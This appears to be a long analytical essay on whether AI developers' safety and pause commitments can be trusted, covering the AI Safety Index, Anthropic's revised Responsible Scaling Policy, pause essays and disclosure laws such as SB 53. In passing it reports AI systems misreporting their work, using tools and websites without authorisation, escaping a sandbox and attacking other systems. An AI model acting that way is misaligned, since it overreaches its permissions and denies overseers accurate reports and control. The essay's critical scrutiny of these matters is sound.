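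The ranking also doesn't measure honesty. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the biggest developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of those ten barely build models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them, and it is unclear why they signed it.

Several companies have also assessed their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. Neither claim appears to be a lie, but the promises are so loose that a company and an outsider can sincerely disagree about whether one has been kept.

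### A panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, assesses more broadly how responsibly the companies behave. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They had public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weigh the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

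Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

The grades should be read with some caution. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume their official reports are truthful, which is a large assumption when the question is whether to believe them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are well known for warning about advanced AI. Two of the indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but a company could behave well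 without doing either. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to inspect and modify.

A company can also get a bad grade without breaking a promise, because it may never have made one. But the Index does help to identify some broken promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among 16 companies that pledged to develop frameworks for managing severe risks. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had published no framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The two companies may have internal documents, but the pledge also called for transparency towards outsiders.

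The Index's most useful finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This finding doesn't depend on the panel's judgment, because readers can check it by comparing the companies' old documents with their new ones, and Anthropic's are the easiest to follow.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

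Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards ready if a model gained certain capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

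The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows what became of it:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Still no training or deployment without adequate safeguards, but a general argument replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it |
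| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause whatever rivals do; adds regular public Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Anthropic may pause in other cases too; a trust gains a say over outside reviewers; fewer staff must see the full Risk Reports |

Anthropic did keep part of the original promise. In May 2025 it began applying the ASL-3 safeguards to the models that needed them, and Anthropic (2026) says that in ambiguous cases it did so without waiting for proof that a model required them. The company says the cost was reasonable, but the later levels, which it had left largely undefined, looked much more expensive.

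In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but only "highly capable" ones, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay, but may stop once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. In a close race with at least one careless rival, which seems the most likely situation, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

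Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before the promise had been tested. It also found that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security levels alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

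GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, also reports the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. This was a real defect from the start, because the promise always depended on the judgement of the company, which had the most to lose. But removing those consequences also removes most of the promise's value.

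### Deception or a change of mind?

In late 2025, before version 3.0, some people close to the field argued that nobody should take Anthropic's word unless its governance changed. Their objections went beyond the policy. They said its leaders had given early investors and recruits the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but that in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as doing so. They accused it of lobbying to weaken safety bills in California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. They also complained of severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and doubted that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, could restrain anyone.

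One reply was that this evidence was worth collecting but the verdict was too crude. People who run AI companies sometimes have to change their minds, and a list of actions that contradict earlier statements doesn't distinguish this from deceit. The critic should also say whether "untrustworthy" means less reliable than other AI developers, than companies in general, or than some other standard.

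The critics replied that intent doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the next promise. As in the dispute over the word "lie", this is mostly right, but it doesn't answer the demand for a comparison.

The reply does suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the company's intentions. The test is whether the company made a dated, specific promise, whether it announced the change before acting on it, and who gained from the change.

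| What people relied on | Promise on record? | Dated and specific? | Change announced? | Who gained from the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying behind the frontier | Disputed, from private conversations | No | No | Anthropic, which could sell better models |
| Defining the next level's tests early | Yes | Yes | In a changelog | Anthropic, which had less to prepare |
| Guarding weights against insiders | Yes | Yes | In the month the standard took effect | Anthropic, which had less to build |
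| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Yes, with room to revise it | Dated, but vague about later levels | On the day it took effect | Anthropic, and perhaps the public if its argument is right |

Some Anthropic staff have said that holding back from advancing the AI frontier was a priority for a while but never a commitment. The investors have no document as evidence, so calling this a broken promise goes too far. It is still a good reason to discount private reassurance from anyone who is raising money. Anthropic could easily have written the promise down if it had meant to keep it.

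The change on insiders looks worse because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to start meeting it. Anthropic says the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That may well be correct, but given the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic reached this view before or after it found the standard hard to meet.

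The pause is the hardest case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the new version and points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. In the LessWrong comments on the piece, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as exactly the kind of explicit commitment that outsiders should hold them to.

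So Anthropic was using an exit it had built in in 2023, when it foresaw that rivals might not follow, which makes "we changed our minds" a slightly odd description. Fewer people would feel cheated now if its staff had mentioned the exit as often as they mentioned the pause. A company can also go back on its word without any one person doing so. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

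A promise like this one benefits a company long before the company has to keep it. The promise to pause could attract cautious researchers and goodwill from the first day, but Anthropic would have to pause only when a model became dangerous. Outsiders should be wary when a company drops a promise shortly before it would have to act on it.

However, Anthropic could have avoided publicly rewriting its policy by defining the missing safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company intent on deceiving people would probably have chosen it. The public rewrite is therefore decent evidence against plain deceit, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic will keep its next difficult commitment.

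Anthropic did no worse than its main rivals, who retreated from similar pledges and got lower grades, but it fell well short of what its own staff had encouraged people to expect.

Anthropic's newer promises are specific and so easier to check. It now commits to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, to hiring an outside party about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures, and to letting former staff raise safety concerns whatever other agreements they sign. But it gives up far less by keeping these promises than it would by pausing. The trust that critics thought too weak can now approve the outside reviewers, but only the board has to approve changes to the policy itself, "in consultation with" the trust.

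### Costly acts that fit the words

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe, Zeff reported. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

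A company that put safety first would do this, but an indifferent one might too if it had other reasons, and OpenAI had several.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly small sacrifice. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so customers weren't left waiting. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Few businesses want an agent that misreports its work and uses services nobody approved, and OpenAI could expect complaints or lawsuits if it sold one.

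*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026) adds that OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day. The conference gave OpenAI a reason not to cancel, since a cancelled product is awkward to explain to developers, but a reputation for caution may have been worth more that week.

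Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI was following a rule or making a choice when it cancelled the model. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had urged it to make its safety thresholds measurable and to end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers. If OpenAI had published a maximum rate of deception in advance and then cancelled a model for exceeding it, outsiders could count that as a promise kept. As things stand, they can't predict which other models it would cancel.

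Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of its aims. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company indifferent to those concerns would have had much less reason to refuse, although Anthropic may have refused partly to please its own staff.

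It is unclear whether the limits held in practice. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. It is hard to see how he could be sure of that without knowing what the system had done.

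## How should AI developers' statements about slowing down be read?

A few months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own, it published an essay in favour of being able to pause along with everyone else. OpenAI followed within days, and by December the heads of both companies had written about limiting their own work. These texts are public and dated, so readers can compare each with what the company did next.

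### Two essays in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote it, don't think this has happened yet, but they give figures to show how fast Anthropic is moving towards it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In one regular test, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make it run faster. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

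Favaro and Clark are much less exact about slowing down. They want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. If such checks existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other leading developers verifiably did so too. They say a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but they don't specify any of these.

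Four days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation to coordinate leading AI work. One of its goals would be to make joint action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". The essay, which Altman wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also lists OpenAI's three main goals as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The idea of slowing down was not new to OpenAI, which had raised the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" in an earlier post.

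Many outlets overstated what the two companies had written. Fortune (2026) said Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) made the same mistake, but also noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) was closer to the text because it described a plan to halt if the risks rose, rather than a call to halt now.

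### ControlAI's objection

In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, corrects the headlines and argues that both companies are deliberately vague about restraint but clear about automating AI research. It says that people who fear AI hear concern, investors hear that progress will continue, and neither company has committed itself to anything. ControlAI concludes that the statements about automating research show what the companies are really trying to do.

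It supports this with examples of AI developers changing their positions. Two years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a pause the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China and was pushing to override state AI laws. In spring 2026 OpenAI endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability.

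ControlAI's other evidence is Clark's CNN interview about the essay. By its account, when Anderson Cooper asked about the dangers, Clark avoided the subject of losing human control and compared AI systems to hundreds or thousands of new colleagues whom people would have to learn to trust. When Cooper asked whether the industry should slow down or pause, Clark began, "We're going to keep building it." A reader who went back to the interview posted more of both answers. Clark had ended the first by talking about loss of control, and in the second he went on to talk about easing off the accelerator. ControlAI quoted him accurately but left these parts out. His full answers match the essay fairly well, since he wants to keep building now and be able to slow down later.

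Other readers answered that the position is coherent. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions can see the option to pause as one of those precautions and still think that pausing today would give up great benefits. Someone who expects extinction on the present course will read the same statement as stalling. The two disagree about the facts, and neither has to be manipulating anyone. Anthropic also hedges partly because it can't know what its rivals will do.

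One critic asked why companies that are already racing would need to placate people who want them to race. That objection is weaker, because investors pay in advance and want to be assured that the race will continue.

### Why racing now doesn't settle it

ControlAI is right about what the companies are doing, but it doesn't follow that they would refuse a joint slowdown. Suppose there are only two developers, and each can race or slow down. Here is how three kinds of company might rank the possible results, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst:

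| Kind of company | Both slow down | Only this company races | Both race | Only this company slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep a deal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Would cheat on a deal | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wants no deal | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each of these companies will race if the other developer does, because slowing down alone is the worst result for all of them. So Anthropic automating its research as fast as it can doesn't show which kind of company it is. Any of them could also publish Anthropic's sentence about pausing if others verifiably did. Even a company that wants no deal can publish it safely if it expects nobody to meet the condition.

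Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name, "prisoner's dilemma", for the case in which both developers would cheat on a deal to slow down. Even then, both would prefer an enforced deal to a race.

The companies would start to behave differently from one another once somebody tried to make a slowdown deal possible. A company that would keep the deal has reason to fund ways of checking training runs and to let inspectors in. A company that would cheat also wants a deal, but with checks it can evade. A company that wants no deal will find fault with every proposal.

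This makes a small promise at the end of Favaro and Clark's essay more useful than the sentence that made the headlines. They promised to bring policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies together "in the coming months" and to publish the results. Holding meetings is easy for Anthropic, but outsiders can check whether it held them and whether the published results specify what would trigger a pause and who would decide.

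The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a much harsher test. The developer with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard complained that Anthropic, then in the lead, was doing the opposite. He was wrong to claim that his rule would by definition stop the frontier advancing, since a rival could use the model to build a better one. Accepting the rule would be strong evidence of sincerity, but refusing it is weak evidence of bad faith, because even a company that would keep a joint agreement to slow down has reason not to do so alone.

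### Comparing what each audience hears

*What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* (Ozzie Gooen, 2024) is a forerunner of ControlAI's method. It lists a dozen claims that OpenAI seemed to be making at once and notes whom several of them would please. Recruits like to hear that OpenAI will probably build transformative AI. Regulators and the public like to hear that it cares a lot about safety and is making nothing dangerous, while investors want to know that safety won't put it at a disadvantage. Gooen found the claims incompatible and advised readers to ignore them all and look only at what OpenAI did. Gooen thought it was behaving like any fast-growing technology start-up.

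Commenters pointed out that Gooen hadn't shown that OpenAI made all these claims. One had never seen it say that its work wasn't dangerous, or that its non-profit structure wouldn't inconvenience shareholders. Gooen conceded that the claim about danger was implicit in how OpenAI's leaders spoke, and agreed that the argument needed sources. Others cited Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI and a later statement he signed, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gooen thought the later statement was too general to be much evidence, since it could mean that somebody else should deal with the problem.

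These objections seriously weaken the argument. Two claims that contradict each other show that a speaker is wrong only if the speaker made both. A listener's impression of what a company "seems to be saying" may contain contradictions that the listener supplied. ControlAI did better because it quoted the companies, though it left out the important part of Clark's quotation.

Gooen's advice to look only at actions also goes too far. Gooen would have been "quite surprised" if OpenAI had followed through much on its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, within one to three years. A little over two years later, in August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the framework's critical level for hacking, and moved it into more secure computing environments. Outsiders could recognise this as follow-through, rather than only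 an engineering decision, because the framework was written down.

Gooen also suggested questions for anyone interviewing Altman. One was what OpenAI will do if international coordination fails, since OpenAI says that safe AGI needs it. Neither of the June essays answers this.

### The chief scientist's warning

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, left out "for much longer". With those words included, the statement allows for OpenAI to continue at maximum speed for now.

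Pachocki wrote that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This promise goes further than the one Anthropic made in June because it doesn't depend on rivals. But he doesn't define "as needed", and he signed the essay alone. Altman called the essay important, and OpenAI's policy post responding to it asked the whole industry for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

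Elsewhere he explains, with unusual frankness, that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks speeding up is right for the field as a whole. The admission is decent evidence of what he believes, because it is unflattering for a company to admit doing something it may think the whole field should avoid. It is also consistent with any of the three kinds of company in the table.

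OpenAI had already slowed down a little by then. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running. The Next Web gives details from a second post OpenAI published the same day as Pachocki's essay. After OpenAI found in July that agents had compromised its research systems, it stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. In the week after it restricted Astra in August, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59.2%. The computing power going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

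Those percentages imply that, out of every 100 chips, the number running Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10 and the number running other models rose from 75 to 88, so 98 were still in use. The restriction protected people from one model but barely slowed the company. There is good reason to believe these figures, because OpenAI published them itself even though they make its sacrifice look smaller than a reader would have guessed.

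Later in September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Both acts fit Pachocki's promise, though the pause came after OpenAI's agents had misbehaved.

### Two proposals on 30 November

On 30 November both companies published proposals within hours of each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every leading developer should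 be willing to make this commitment.

That sounds absolute, but a developer that judged its own safeguards could always decide that it had given up nothing. A limit just above OpenAI's current models would restrict it a great deal, while one well above any model it plans to train would not restrict it for years. In the same post, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

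Altman had set a stricter standard earlier in the month. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reports him telling the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make such a case. If he means this to apply to OpenAI, the company could publish its case before its next large training run.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes an action as well as a proposal. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that leading American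 developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. A commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may set it back more in the long run.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, a very mild version of Howard's rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that would keep a deal might ask everyone to do more than it does alone. The gap between the two waiting periods would look worse if the proposed law exempted Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's other proposals, which include outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same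 access as employees.

The delay is the best evidence in the series that a company will give something up without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's current policy, which requires a delay only in two narrow cases, doesn't seem to have called for it. ControlAI's June prediction that little would change in the companies' actions now looks too strong. But only Anthropic knows whether it could have started in November, and a company that was short of chips or data would have given the same noble reason. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, but if investors reward delays, even a company with no interest in safety may want to announce one.

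### Kaplan's reply

Earlier in November, Pachocki had suggested measuring the limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that each developer stop at agreed limits until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

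Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered that proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve problems. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit, use its spare computing power for reinforcement learning, and produce a far more capable model that still complied.

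This objection is technically sound, and it would also suit a company whose strength lay in reinforcement learning. Developers have reason to favour whichever measure would stop their rivals first. Outsiders can't tell from the argument alone whether this incentive influenced Pachocki or Kaplan.

Both companies gave something up by publishing the figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that doing so shows competitors where OpenAI stands. He also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thanked the company and added "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure within days. On a small scale, the two companies did what they say they would do about slowing down, with one moving first and the other following, though publishing a graph sacrifices much less than surrendering a lead would.

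Each of these texts fits at least one less flattering aim, and for each there is something the company could do that would count against that aim:

| Text | Another aim that would produce the same words | What would count against that aim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | To look both powerful and responsible before selling shares | Publishing a specific plan for a pause, and paying for the checks it needs |
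| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | To avoid looking less careful than Anthropic | Backing an international body that could delay OpenAI's own models |
| Pachocki, 6 September | To present interruptions that security failures had forced as a policy | Cutting total computing power for frontier training when nothing has gone wrong |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | To propose limits too high to matter | Naming a limit that OpenAI's next model would exceed, and stopping there |
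| Amodei, 30 November | To get credit for a delay that had other causes | Keeping to the 14-day wait after a rival releases a stronger model |
| Kaplan, 4 December | To steer limits away from Anthropic's strengths | Proposing a measure on which Anthropic would have to stop first |

Anthropic's delay will probably give readers the earliest chance to check a developer's statement about slowing down against what it does. Amodei said the delay would last "at least" six weeks and was meant to improve security and alignment. If pretraining starts in January, the company could show what it improved in the meantime. If the improvements aren't ready by then, a second delay would be much stronger evidence of its aims than the first, because Anthropic would be missing a date it had announced to its investors.

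## How can transparency expose or deter deception?

Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by its six-week delay, but enough transparency would let them find out. Transparency can make a company's claims checkable and false ones punishable, make silence conspicuous, and let insiders correct the record. Governments, campaigners and the companies themselves tried all of these in 2026. Most of what came out of these efforts concerns companies' activities, such as which tests they ran or which systems their agents broke into, and much less concerns their aims.

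### What the law makes developers publish

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law written for the most advanced AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

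Each of these companies has to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. It also has to publish a transparency report with every new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, the report gives the results of the company's risk assessments and discloses any role outside evaluators played. About every three months, the company also sends the state its assessment of the risks from using its own models internally.

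New York and the European Union have comparable rules. The EU's are in its AI Act, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data, and in some cases summaries of safety documents |
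| What only officials see | Incident reports and assessments of internal use | Incident reports | Full safety frameworks and reports on the riskiest models |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
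| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the list of states with such a law. The penalties differ widely. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million, as much as California could collect for 600 violations.

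*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Developers know most about the risks, so the state trusts them to write their own rules and disclose the evidence, and officials then check their claims. The checking is less developed so far, and the report concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, so hostility towards the industry is unlikely to explain these criticisms.

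The biggest gap concerns incidents. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake.

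The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which, according to Mayer Brown (2025), includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. A model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) shows that late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

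In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, The Next Web, 2026). The request is weak evidence that its aims have changed, because OpenAI had already had to admit to the attack, and a wider duty to report would also bind its rivals. Its lobbying on the exact wording would be better evidence, as it was in Brussels.

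Even with a perfect definition, the public would learn little from incident reports for now. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and won't start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. So if readers have never heard of a developer filing a report, that isn't evidence in its favour.

The duty to publish frameworks is more useful for learning about companies' aims. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Anthropic voluntarily kept a changelog, and readers could see which promises it dropped as they became burdensome. Large developers in California now have to publish a similar record.

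### The missing risk tiers

The law has also led to an accusation that anyone can check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assign every new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

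Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and gave none of them a tier in any category. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law lets companies choose their own rules but then requires them to follow those rules.

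OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had put Astra at the highest level for hacking. A reader could therefore learn roughly what a tier would have shown about hacking. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, and an assessment under that framework isn't obviously a substitute for the tiers promised in a different document.

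The omission is poor evidence of deceit. It began in June, before the Hugging Face attack made loss of control embarrassing, and a company with two overlapping frameworks could easily forget one. It is better evidence that the newer framework carried little weight inside OpenAI, because anyone following it to prepare a launch would have noticed that four ratings were missing.

If California proved all three violations and imposed the maximum, OpenAI would owe $3 million, one ten-thousandth of what SoftBank invested in it.

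### When a false claim can cost money

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

A ban like this can make honest statements more informative even if the state never fines anybody. In the invented group of 2,000 companies, 500 would put safety first. Suppose 475 of those 500 make a claim specific enough to be false, such as "we follow our framework before every launch", and fear of a penalty cuts the number of other companies making it to 450. A reader who hears the claim should then raise their estimate of the chance that the company would put safety first from 25% to 51%.

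A commenter on LessWrong's *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophe in interviews and blog posts, since any statement might later look misleading. This is a reasonable worry. If only 300 of the safety-first companies made the claim, the reader's estimate after hearing it would be 40% instead of 51%. But large developers can't go completely silent, since they have to publish frameworks and reports. The ban would mostly discourage candid essays and interviews, which nobody requires.

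The fine itself seems too small to have much effect. A company that expects to make $10 million from a false claim, and thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, would lose only $500,000 on average from a $1 million fine. If the ban deters anyone, it is probably because a public finding of dishonesty would hurt a company far more than the fine.

Older consumer law covers much more than catastrophes. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so the law is closer to Gabriel Alfour's position than to Scott Alexander's in the dispute over the word "lie". The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it finalised an order against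 DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000.

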